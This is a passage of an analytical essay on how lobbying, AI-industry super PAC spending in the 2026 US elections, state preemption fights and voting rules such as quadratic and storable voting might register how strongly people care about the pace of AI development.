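When both sides organise perfectly, lobbying leans towards the option with the larger total willingness to pay, but when neither does, it favours the present pace by about the same margin whichever option has the larger total. The table illustrates a limit to Becker's argument that he himself pointed out, which is that a group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its rivals.

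Even good information from lobbying can cost more than it is worth. With stakes of $9,400 and $6,400, two perfectly organised sides would together spend about $3,800, which is more than the $3,000 difference between their stakes.

### Lobbying in Washington

AI companies have increased their lobbying quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent 61% more on lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. POGO puts the quarter's total at about $7.5 million, but the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting,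 because Nvidia uses the tax law definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare but don't fully explain POGO's higher total, so the total from the filings is safer to use.

Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same quarter, slightly more than those three companies reported together and the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Much of that probably has nothing to do with the pace of AI.

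Lobbying totals also don't show whether a company supports or opposes regulation. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Over the first nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million. Anthropic, the bigger spender, has also funded a political network that wants stricter rules. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject in a filing doesn't show which side a company takes, and that spending doesn't measure results.

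### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, has been the industry's main legislative aim. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and a lenient set would suit many of them best. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by the CCIA's count.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Wilson's scheme suggests that this preemption should have passed quietly, since a few companies would gain and the loss of protection would be spread over everyone else. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second Republican attempt that November. According to NOTUS, both attempts failed because members of both parties objected.

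Preemption would hurt state governments as well as consumers, which helps to explain why attempts at it have failed. State governments would lose power, and they are organised, with lawyers, lobbyists and allies in Congress. In November 2026 governors from both parties called for a national framework that keeps the states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop his AI transparency bill. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reports that he made opposition to AI money part of his campaign for the state Senate and won.

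President Trump then tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to do. An order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the CCIA had asked him to veto.

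The leading bill in Congress has shifted towards allowing more state regulation. A draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill they introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, covered only developers of the largest models and barred states from adding new duties in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, two weeks after the midterms, Trahan published a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

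The timing fits the median voter model. Democrats won at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, which moved the median legislator towards regulation, and the bill followed. Opponents of strong state powers still have a case. CCIA president Matt Schruers argued at a December panel that conflicting rules burden small businesses most, and Fiefia replied that three years "is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, notes that both agreed AI needs more oversight.

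The rules that make preemption hard to pass also make federal limits on AI hard to pass. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The decisive senator is therefore the 60th most favourable to regulation, or the 67th if the president vetoes the bill. If the hundred people needed 67 votes to slow AI down, the 64 who want to would lose and companies would go on setting the pace. An industry that wants no federal limits only has to block a bill, which takes much less support than passing one.

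### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the midterms. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules, and its largest backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and most of its money comes from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Each also works with a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, according to the tracker run by Citation Needed.

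News reports differ widely on how much the two networks spent. NDTV Profit reported after the election that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, had spent more than $63 million. Election filings support smaller figures for direct campaign spending, with Leading the Future spending more than Public First.

| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
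|---|---|---|
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Direct spending by July | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Primaries | $27.4 million | About $23.3 million |
| General election | About $10 million | About $1.1 million by late October |

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in filings that the Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* attributes $27.38 million to Leading the Future, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. By late October, the two had spent about $8.5 million on the general election (Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026)), including $7.4 million from Leading the Future (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*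 (2026)).

Leading the Future's $54 million is probably all the money that left its accounts, including spending on staff and state races. Its committees had raised $75.8 million by July, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it finished with just over $20 million. Public First's figure may include advertising by its nonprofit and gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million it gave to a group supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law.

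The totals can be inflated in two other ways. Leading the Future moved $20 million to its own affiliates before July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so adding up the committees' separate totals would count that money twice. It also announced that it had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), but filings show $50.1 million raised in 2025 (Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026)) and about $25 million in early 2026. The $140 million apparently included promised donations, and Brockman later withdrew one of $25 million.

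#### Win rates and safe seats

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85%) won, with two of its races still uncalled at the time. Public First backed 17, and 10 (59%) won. But Leading the Future chose many candidates who were almost certain to win. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning and 8 with a 30% chance would expect about 41 winners even if its money had no effect.

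Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Giving to likely winners may buy the goodwill of people who will be in office, but it makes the PACs' win rate useless as a measure of influence.

#### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was one of several candidates. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him according to news outlets, though Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million. Bores lost, although on either figure the side that favoured regulation spent at least 1.6 times as much as its opponent.

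The result is weak evidence about what voters thought of AI regulation, since Leading the Future opposed Bores but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The campaign against Bores may still have shown other legislators that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, a tactic the crypto industry had used in 2024. Bores argued that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The backlash also cost Leading the Future a promised $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected.

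#### Competitive races

In November, AI money did badly in competitive races. The amounts in this table come mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and those for the Montana race come from Stan.

| Race | AI money | Result for the spender |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future and a linked group | Lost |
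| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary, from Public First | Lost in November |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, from Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, from Leading the Future | Lost in November |
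| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. The estimates for Graham probably differ because some counts leave out the linked group, Building the Future. White's headline total of $250 million combines AI and crypto money. Her finding that the industries' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning also covers both industries. More than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending in one Ohio race. AI super PACs alone spent $79 million across 68 seats.

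All the losing candidates in the table were Republicans in a year when Democrats won both chambers, so AI money may have had little to do with their defeats. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, and her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that AI hurt her, but a swing large enough to elect Democrats in South Carolina must have had other causes too. Money seemed to work better in the primaries earlier in the year. On election night, White's *Election results* counted 88 seats where AI or crypto groups had spent on primaries, and the groups got the result they wanted in 80. Many of the winners were probably favourites already.

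Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. Elected officials therefore had a reason to distance themselves from AI super PACs even after benefiting from their spending.

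### Industry is not one bloc

Public First spends money in support of AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim also conflicts with the positions of some industry leaders. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. More than 1,100 AI workers also asked in 2026 for a way to slow down.

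These people could mean what they say and still work as fast as they can. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or to slow down, and each company's profit, after allowing for the danger to itself, is as follows:

| | Other company slows | Other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | $3 billion | $0 |
| This company races | $4 billion | $2 billion |

Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn $2 billion each. Both would prefer a joint slowdown, in which each would earn $3 billion. Each would therefore pay up to $1 billion for a rule that binds them both, and up to $2 billion to avoid slowing down alone while its rival races. Judged only by its market behaviour, each company would appear to support speed, even though it would gain from a joint slowdown. Competition law can hinder such agreements, which may be why OpenAI lobbied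 for antitrust protection when competitors share information.

Companies may also support a slowdown out of self-interest. A slowdown that applies to everyone protects the companies already in front, and an expensive safety rule hurts a small rival more than a large one. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that benefit its business. If a company is motivated by both fear of AI and self-interest, its support for a slowdown overstates its fear by the amount it expects to gain from weaker competition.

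The AI workers' request is harder to explain by self-interest, because many of them own shares in their employers and could lose money if development slowed. But signing a statement requires little sacrifice, and a coordinated slowdown might not reduce the shares' value much. The signatures show that people with inside knowledge disagree about the pace, but not how much each would give up to change it.

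### Costs that fall on towns and risks that fall on everyone

Local data center fights follow Olson's argument in reverse, because the small group with large stakes opposes the project. If a project would cut the value of a $300,000 house by 5%, the homeowner stands to lose $15,000, and neighbours can see who turns up to the meeting. Residents in several towns have organised on that basis, and voters backed limits in 40 of 41 local measures in November 2026.

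Their success can also reduce total value. Suppose a data center would be worth $1 to each of 200 million AI users and would cost each of 5,000 residents $10,000. The gains are $200 million and the losses $50 million, but the town would vote against it. If every suitable town did the same, development might slow for reasons unrelated to its danger. Developers also have concentrated gains, so in practice these contests are often between two organised groups, while the users stay out of them.

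Olson's reasoning is most familiar from cases such as sugar tariffs, which cost each consumer so little that hardly anyone notices. By contrast, a 1% risk of death from an AI catastrophe, though spread over the whole population, is large for each person, equivalent to losing about $100,000 at the value that US agencies put on a life. One might expect people with that much at stake to organise as readily as investors do.

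Large personal stakes don't produce large donations, because the effect of each contribution shrinks as total political spending grows. In Tullock's model, if each side has spent $50 million, another dollar raises a side's chance of winning by 1 in 200 million. A person with $100,000 at stake would gain a twentieth of a cent on average from giving that dollar, and only someone with more than $200 million at stake would gain more than they gave. Together, the 170 million or so American adults who think AI is moving too fast would gain about $85,000 from each extra dollar, if they all believed in the 1% risk and a slowdown removed it. The lack of large donations is therefore no evidence that people feel safe.

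The model overestimates the effect of campaign spending, since Public First outspent its opponents in the Bores primary and lost. If spending has less effect, a small donation is even less worthwhile. People who fear a catastrophe have more reason to vote on the issue than to donate, because voting takes little effort.

### Telling intensity from access to money

If spending reflected only how much each side had at stake, an analyst could use Tullock's model to infer the ratio of stakes from the ratio of spending. Direct spending in the filings is about 1.5 to 1 in favour of light regulation, but the totals reported after the election are about 1.2 to 1 in favour of stricter rules. Which side appears to have more at stake therefore depends on how spending is defined, and both ratios describe a few donors rather than the millions of people on each side.

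Lobbying budgets can also be tiny compared with the stakes. Nvidia spent about $6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 and was worth about $6 trillion in October, so it spent roughly a dollar for every million dollars of its value. A slowdown that cut that value by 1% would cost its owners $60 billion. The budget is therefore weak evidence of whether they stand to lose $6 billion or $600 billion.

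Companies also spend money to protect some gains that are not gains to society as a whole. Suppose a law would move $1 billion of sales from one AI company to another without changing the pace of development. Each company might spend millions on the fight, although the law would produce no net gain or loss for society. An analyst should count the value of faster progress to users, workers and shareholders, and leave out money that only changes hands.

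To help separate the remaining motives, researchers could compare donors of similar wealth who own shares in AI companies with those who don't. If both kinds of donor gave equally to organisations that favour fast development, the donations would reflect wealth or general politics more than a stake in AI. If shareholders gave far more, that would be evidence that expected profit motivates them. Donations from people without shares could show whether some pay for speed or caution out of conviction.

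Such a study would need data on who gave the money, which are often missing. The nonprofits on both sides can keep their donors secret, and Bot Mutiny reports that Sledge's analysis found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. For ordinary citizens, the number of people who make a sacrifice is more informative than the sum they raise. A thousand people who each give a day's pay are better evidence that a concern is widely felt than one investor who gives the same total, though neither case shows what the people who gave nothing would have paid.

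## Voting rules that count how much people care

People who care little often don't vote, so ordinary elections already give some weight to strong feelings. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, found that this can be enough for a majority vote to follow the mean preference instead of the median. In their model of a large election where voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, turnout adjusts until most of those who vote favour the option with the greatest total welfare.

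People in the model vote if their stake, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the result, is more than the cost of voting. Suppose that chance is 1% and the hundred people's costs of voting range evenly from $0 to $20. Each of the 64 who want a slowdown gains $1 on average by voting, so the 5% whose cost is below $1 vote. Among the 36 who prefer the present pace, 28 gain $0.50 each on average, so 2.5% of them vote, and the other 8 gain $10 each, so half of them vote. On average, 4.7 people vote for the present pace and 3.2 for slowing down, the same ratio as the two sides' total stakes of $9,400 and $6,400.

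The match is fragile. If the chance of deciding the vote were 4%, all of the 8 would vote, and because nobody can vote twice, the rest of their stake would not count. Slowing down would then win by 12.8 votes to 10.8. In a large electorate the chance is too small for this limit to matter. With the chance back at 1%, slowing down would win by 6.4 to 4.7 if voting cost the 64 half as much as everyone else, perhaps because more of them were retired. In the published version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (2015) let stakes, costs and the size of the electorate vary at random. They identified conditions that guarantee the utilitarian choice wins a large election, and showed that it can lose without them.

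Real turnout also differs from turnout in the model. If the chance of deciding a national election is 1 in 10 million, a person with $100,000 at stake gains one cent on average by voting, yet more than 100 million Americans vote. Most of them must have other reasons, such as duty or habit, so turnout is weak evidence of who has the most at stake in the pace of AI.

### Trading and buying votes

Legislators can act on a strong preference by trading votes. A senator from a farming state might support a slowdown she cares little about in return for a colleague's vote on farm subsidies. Such trades benefit both senators but can hurt everyone else. Suppose there are three states, and senators A and B each want a project that is worth $5 million to their own state and costs each of the other two $3 million. Each project would lose by 2 to 1 on its own, which is the right result because its total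 cost exceeds its benefit. If A and B trade votes, both projects pass, their states gain $2 million each, and the third state loses $6 million.

If buyers could check how people voted, ordinary voters could sell their votes. To win, the 8 need 15 of the 64 to change sides. A voter with $100 at stake who thinks one vote has a 2% chance of deciding the outcome loses $2 on average by selling it. The 8 might therefore win for little more than $30, even if total willingness to pay were higher for slowing down.

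Britain had a market in votes until 1872, when the secret ballot ended it because buyers could no longer tell whether sellers had voted as promised. *Democracy, Interest Groups, and the Price of Votes* (Anderson and Tollison, 1988) cites a price of about £1,500 for a safe seat in Parliament in 1761. Tullock and his fellow economist James Buchanan objected that free trade in votes would help majorities exploit minorities. Anderson and Tollison answer that majority rule already allows this, and that nobody can predict whether a market would make it worse.

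### A rising price for each extra vote

Quadratic voting also lets people buy votes, but from a central fund instead of from each other. Casting $v$ votes on a question costs $v^2$ dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. People can buy fractions of a vote, and the side with more votes wins.

Take a person with a stake of $w$ dollars who thinks that each extra vote has a chance $p$ of deciding the result. On average, buying $v$ votes leaves this person better off by

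$$p w v - v^2$$

An extra vote adds $pw$ to the expected gain and $2v$ to the cost, so the person keeps buying until the two are equal:

$$2v = pw \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{pw}{2}$$

Someone with ten times the stake therefore buys ten times as many votes. If everyone has the same $p$, each side's votes add up to $p/2$ times its total willingness to pay, and the side with the larger total wins.

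With $p = 0.02$, each of the 64 who favor slowing down buys 1 vote. On the other side, each of the 28 buys half a vote and each of the 8 buys 10, so keeping the present pace wins by 94 votes to 64. If the 8 had only $500 each at stake, they would buy 5 votes each and slowing down would win by 64 to 54. In both cases, the side with the larger total willingness to pay wins.

Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost $1, anyone with $pw$ above $1 would want to buy unlimited votes and everyone else would buy none. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$, the price would rise so fast that large stakes would count for too little. In the original example, the 64 would buy about 0.8 votes each and the 8 would buy only about 2.6 each, so slowing down would win by 52 to 37 even though total willingness to pay favors the other side.

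The derivation assumes that everyone has the same chance of deciding the outcome. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, showed that this is not exactly true when voters respond to one another, but is close enough for most voters. They proved that the rule's expected inefficiency, measured from 0 (always choosing the better option) to 1 (always choosing the worse), shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows.

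The proof covers a choice between two options. It assumes that each person's valuation is drawn independently from the same distribution, which everyone knows and which has a highest and a lowest possible value. Each voter knows their own valuation but not anyone else's. The proof also smooths the outcome near a tie, so that it changes gradually as votes change.

When the mean valuation is zero, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their stakes, and each person buys about a tenth as many in an electorate 10,000 times as large. When the mean is not zero, one side is very likely to win, but a person with an extreme valuation on the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. Lalley and Weyl call such people extremists. The chance that an electorate contains one is inversely proportional to its size, so the rule still works in the limit as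 the electorate grows.

### A fixed budget of voice credits

Voters can also use credits instead of money. Each person might receive 100 voice credits to divide among many questions, and casting $v$ votes on a question would use $v^2$ credits. Suppose the 64 use 9 credits each on the pace of AI, the 28 use 4 each and the 8 use all 100.

| Group | Votes each, paying in dollars | Total | Votes each, paying in credits | Total |
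|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 64, for slowing down | 1 | 64 | 3 | 192 |
| The 28, for the present pace | 0.5 | 14 | 2 | 56 |
| The 8, for the present pace | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80 |

Slowing down wins by 192 votes to 136 when people vote with credits. Each of the 8 then casts only 3.3 times as many votes as each of the 64, compared with ten times as many when they vote with dollars.

The two versions disagree because credits are worthless outside the ballot, so what a person spends on AI depends on what else is on it. If a person has stakes $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ in the various questions, and an equal chance of deciding each, the best use of 100 credits is

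$$v_k = \frac{10\, w_k}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \cdots}}$$

One of the 64 with $100 at stake in AI, $300 in healthcare and $100 in schools would cast about 3 votes on AI, and so would someone whose stakes were all a hundred times as large. Like a fixed number of points, credits keep wealth from affecting the result, but they also hide real differences in how much people have at stake.

The credit version doesn't always favour the majority. Slowing down would lose if each of the 64 spent fewer than about 4.5 credits on it and the others spent the same as before. Spending that little is plausible, since registered voters ranked AI 11th of 16 issues in Pew's autumn survey, and an even split among 16 issues would put only 6.25 credits on each.

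### Trials in California and Colorado

Casella and Sanchez tested a simplified form of quadratic voting on 313 of their Californian respondents. Each person could cast one ordinary vote on each of the four propositions, or heavier votes on fewer of them, up to a single vote that counted double. The outcome on every proposition was the same as under majority voting.

The researchers then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from the answers. In about 30% of them, quadratic voting let a minority win at least one proposition. On the scale where majority voting scored 94%, quadratic voting averaged 98%. That improvement was not statistically significant, and total welfare fell in 31% of the electorates where a minority won something. Many respondents also put too much weight on their favourite issue. Forty percent chose the single double vote, though in theory it was the best choice for only 24%.

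Colorado's House Democrats used quadratic voting in 2019, when they had about $40 million to spend and requests for more than $120 million. The year before, each of them had cast 15 equal votes, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen described to The Colorado Sun (2019) as a "big blob" of bills with similar support. Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) points out that every member has a reason to claim that their own bill matters most. Under quadratic voting, a member who exaggerated one bill's importance would have fewer tokens left for the others.

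Each of the 41 Democrats received 100 tokens to spread over 107 bills. According to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, nobody put all their tokens on one bill. A bill on the pay gap between men and women came first, and health measures took five of the top ten places. Hansen thought many of these bills would have received money under any procedure.

The results were only advisory, and party leaders funded some low-ranked bills they considered essential. Hansen believed his colleagues had deliberately withheld tokens from bills that were sure to pass, such as a referendum on sports betting. If he was right, a low score could mean either that an issue was unimportant or that its outcome looked certain. A ballot on AI would have the same ambiguity if most people thought a slowdown was certain to win or certain to lose. Members of the Senate ranked the bills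 instead, a method Senator Rachel Zenzinger called more straightforward.

The trial ended in court, where a Denver judge called quadratic voting "a useful tool" but barred legislators from using it anonymously because the public had a right to know how they had voted (Roberts, *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*). RadicalxChange, the nonprofit that ran the software, says in *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* that the polls gave leaders clear priorities for five years, but does not compare the results with what other methods would have produced.

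Anonymous voting protects legislators from pressure but makes it harder for voters to hold them to account. A referendum on AI would avoid this conflict, because citizens don't answer to anyone for their votes.

### Quadratic voting as a survey method

Quadratic voting may be most useful for measuring opinions. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten randomly assigned 3,551 US citizens to different ways of answering the same ten policy questions. Some respondents chose how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy, some also rated how important it was to them personally, and some used quadratic voting to divide 100 credits among the policies.

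The researchers then told respondents that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Answers in credits predicted these donations better than answers on the ordinary scale did. Four months later, some of the same people could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. Credits again seemed more informative, though the smaller sample made that result less certain.

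On AI, credits can usefully separate people whom an ordinary scale groups together as "strongly opposed". But Cavaillé and colleagues warn that two people who each spend 9 credits don't necessarily care equally, which matters when adding up their answers. Six percent of the people using credits dropped out, compared with 1% of the others. Few respondents put more than 7 votes on any issue. In the example, if the 8 stopped at 7 votes each, the present pace would lose by 192 to 112.

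Measuring how much people care more accurately doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, describes the only direct test among city decision-makers. It was a pilot that produced descriptive evidence, which can't settle whether their choices improved.

The use of these voting rules closest to AI policy was in a study of how a chatbot should behave. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) asked 114 American internet users to discuss GPT-4's interpretation of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate, and then to vote on how future models should handle such videos. Some used quadratic voting, and others cast votes in direct proportion to their tokens. In some groups everyone had equal tokens, while in others a fifth of the members held four-fifths of the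 tokens.

Participants associated quadratic voting with political equality and thought it was less likely to produce surprising results when everyone had equal tokens. Some doubted that companies would act on the vote. The study did not test whether the outcome matched what participants wanted overall. Nobody appears to have tried quadratic voting on the pace of AI.

### Collusion, wealth and extreme stakes

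Each additional vote costs a person more than the last, so a group can gain by spreading its purchases among its members. In the version of the example where the 8 have $500 each at stake, the 36 supporters of the present pace spend $207 in total and lose by 54 votes to 64. If they split that sum equally, at $5.75 each, they would have 86 votes and win. The 64 can't gain this way because they already spend equal amounts. Collusion therefore helps the side whose stakes are concentrated in a few people, even when that side has the smaller total.

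People who care about different issues can collude too. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) gives an example of two voters with equal budgets who each back a different project. If each spends half their budget on the other's project, both projects receive about 41% more votes. An AI investor could make such a deal with someone who cares only about farm policy.

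Fake voters make the problem much worse. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examined 50 proposals in five online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. At Uniswap, one of the five, an attacker who spread $74,900 over many false identities could match all the honest votes. The same money in one account would have produced less than half a percent as many votes. A public election checks voters' identities, but it can't stop real people from cooperating. A company that gave 5,000 employees $1 each would get 5,000 votes for $5,000, while its owner would have to pay $25 million to cast that many alone.

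According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Weyl showed in 2017 that quadratic voting is somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud. A secret ballot also prevents an employer from checking what its staff did with the money. It offers less protection when the staff own shares and want the same result as the employer.

When people pay in dollars, quadratic voting reproduces total willingness to pay, including its bias towards the rich. Equal credits avoid this.

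A few people with enormous stakes could also upset a national vote. Suppose 170 million Americans who want a slowdown each have $100 at stake and think one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Together they would buy only 850 votes. An investor who stood to lose $1 million could outvote them for about $724,000. In Lalley and Weyl's model, the majority foresees this and buys more votes, until only someone at the extreme end of the range of stakes would try to outvote it. Such a person is unlikely to exist in their model, but some founders of AI companies have billions at stake.

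Small contributions from many people would be a strong defence against a single wealthy buyer. If each of the 170 million spent one cent, they would cast a tenth of a vote each, or 17 million in total, and no individual could afford to match them. But if most people spent a cent out of duty, the result would depend mainly on how many took part, and quadratic voting would behave much like majority voting.

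### Misjudging the odds

Voters have to estimate the chance that their votes will decide the result, and small disagreements about that chance can change who wins. If the 64 believed the chance was 3% and everyone else believed 2%, the 64 would buy 1.5 votes each and win by 96 to 94, although their total willingness to pay is $3,000 lower than the other side's. People who follow politics closely may judge these odds differently from people who don't.

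The odds of a disaster that has never happened are much harder to judge. Suppose 90 people correctly believe that a slowdown would hardly reduce the danger from AI, and would each pay $20 to avoid it. The other 10 overestimate its effect and would each pay $1,000 to get the slowdown. A majority vote rejects the slowdown by 90 to 10, but quadratic voting adopts it because the 10 mistaken people get more votes each, and they would pay $10,000 in total, compared with $1,800 for the other 90.

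If the 10 have the facts right, majority voting gives the wrong result and quadratic voting corrects it. Whether quadratic voting helps therefore depends on whether people with extreme estimates of the risk are better informed than everyone else. Experts disagree enormously about the risk from AI, and no record of past disasters shows whose judgement to trust. Someone who thinks the danger is ten times as large will buy up to ten times as many votes, even if they know no more about it. Majority voting limits the harm any one wild guess can do, because each person gets one vote.

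### Who writes the ballot and who may vote

The choice of options affects the outcome of any vote, as the AI Policy Institute's results for a temporary ban show. Quadratic voting gives whoever writes the ballot two more ways to influence the outcome.

Leaving an issue off the ballot lets voters who would have spent credits on it spend them on the other issues. The voter who cast 3 votes on AI because healthcare mattered more to her would cast 7 if healthcare were not on the ballot. The 8 could not cast more, since they have already spent all their credits on AI. Splitting an issue into several questions also lets those who care about it cast more votes in total. Nine credits buy 3 votes on one question about slowing AI, but about 5.2 votes when divided equally among three questions on safety tests, computing power and data centers.

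Letting the public add questions reduces this control. The Citizens Foundation (2023) reports an exercise in which 1,000 demographically representative Americans ranked statements about the risks of AI over two weeks. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including the five that ranked highest. Participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any single technical risk. The exercise used a different ranking method and didn't cover pace, but it suggests that an expert's list can omit what people care about most.

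A national ballot also leaves out people abroad. In the earlier example, 200 of them would each pay $20 for a slowdown, and together they would buy 40 votes at $p = 0.02$. The slowdown would then win by 104 to 94. Adding other countries might instead favor the present pace, since Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety in India and China than in the United States. Charging dollars would give richer countries more influence, whereas equal credits would favor the most populous countries. This choice would decide much of the outcome, and no world electoral authority exists to make it.

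### The defenders' case

Supporters of quadratic voting can accept many of these objections and still argue that the alternatives are worse. *Voting Squared* argues that supermajority rules, weighted voting and court-protected rights are all attempts to protect minorities with intense preferences, and that each "badly misfire[s]" in ways that include gridlock and corruption. A supermajority rule, for example, lets the 36 block a slowdown even if they hardly care about it, while under quadratic voting they would have to pay to block it.

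Unlike lobbying, the rule is also open to everyone at the same price and doesn't require an organisation. Matt Prewitt, the president of RadicalxChange, told the Colorado Sun that it was an incremental improvement on one person, one vote and "imposes a cost on fanaticism". He hopes it might one day be used in popular elections but doesn't propose replacing all voting now.

The case for these rules is strongest where voters face many issues, understand them reasonably well and are hard to bribe. The pace of AI meets the first condition if legislators put it on a long ballot, but voters understand it poorly. A survey using credits avoids most of the risk because it is advisory, so a mistake can't by itself stop or speed up research.

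### Storable votes and citizens' assemblies

Storable votes are a simpler way to count intensity. In the version that Casella and Sanchez tested, everyone casts an ordinary vote on each proposition and has one extra vote to use on any of them. Simulations based on their 306 respondents produced minority wins in 35% of electorates, and storable votes scored 85% on average, against 71% for majority voting. With both samples combined, storable votes scored 94% and quadratic voting 97%, compared with 89% for majority voting. None of these differences in average scores was statistically significant.

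People don't need to understand the theory for the method to work. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that participants in laboratory experiments used more votes on the decisions that mattered more to them. They did not follow the best strategy exactly, but the groups came very close to the efficiency the theory predicted.

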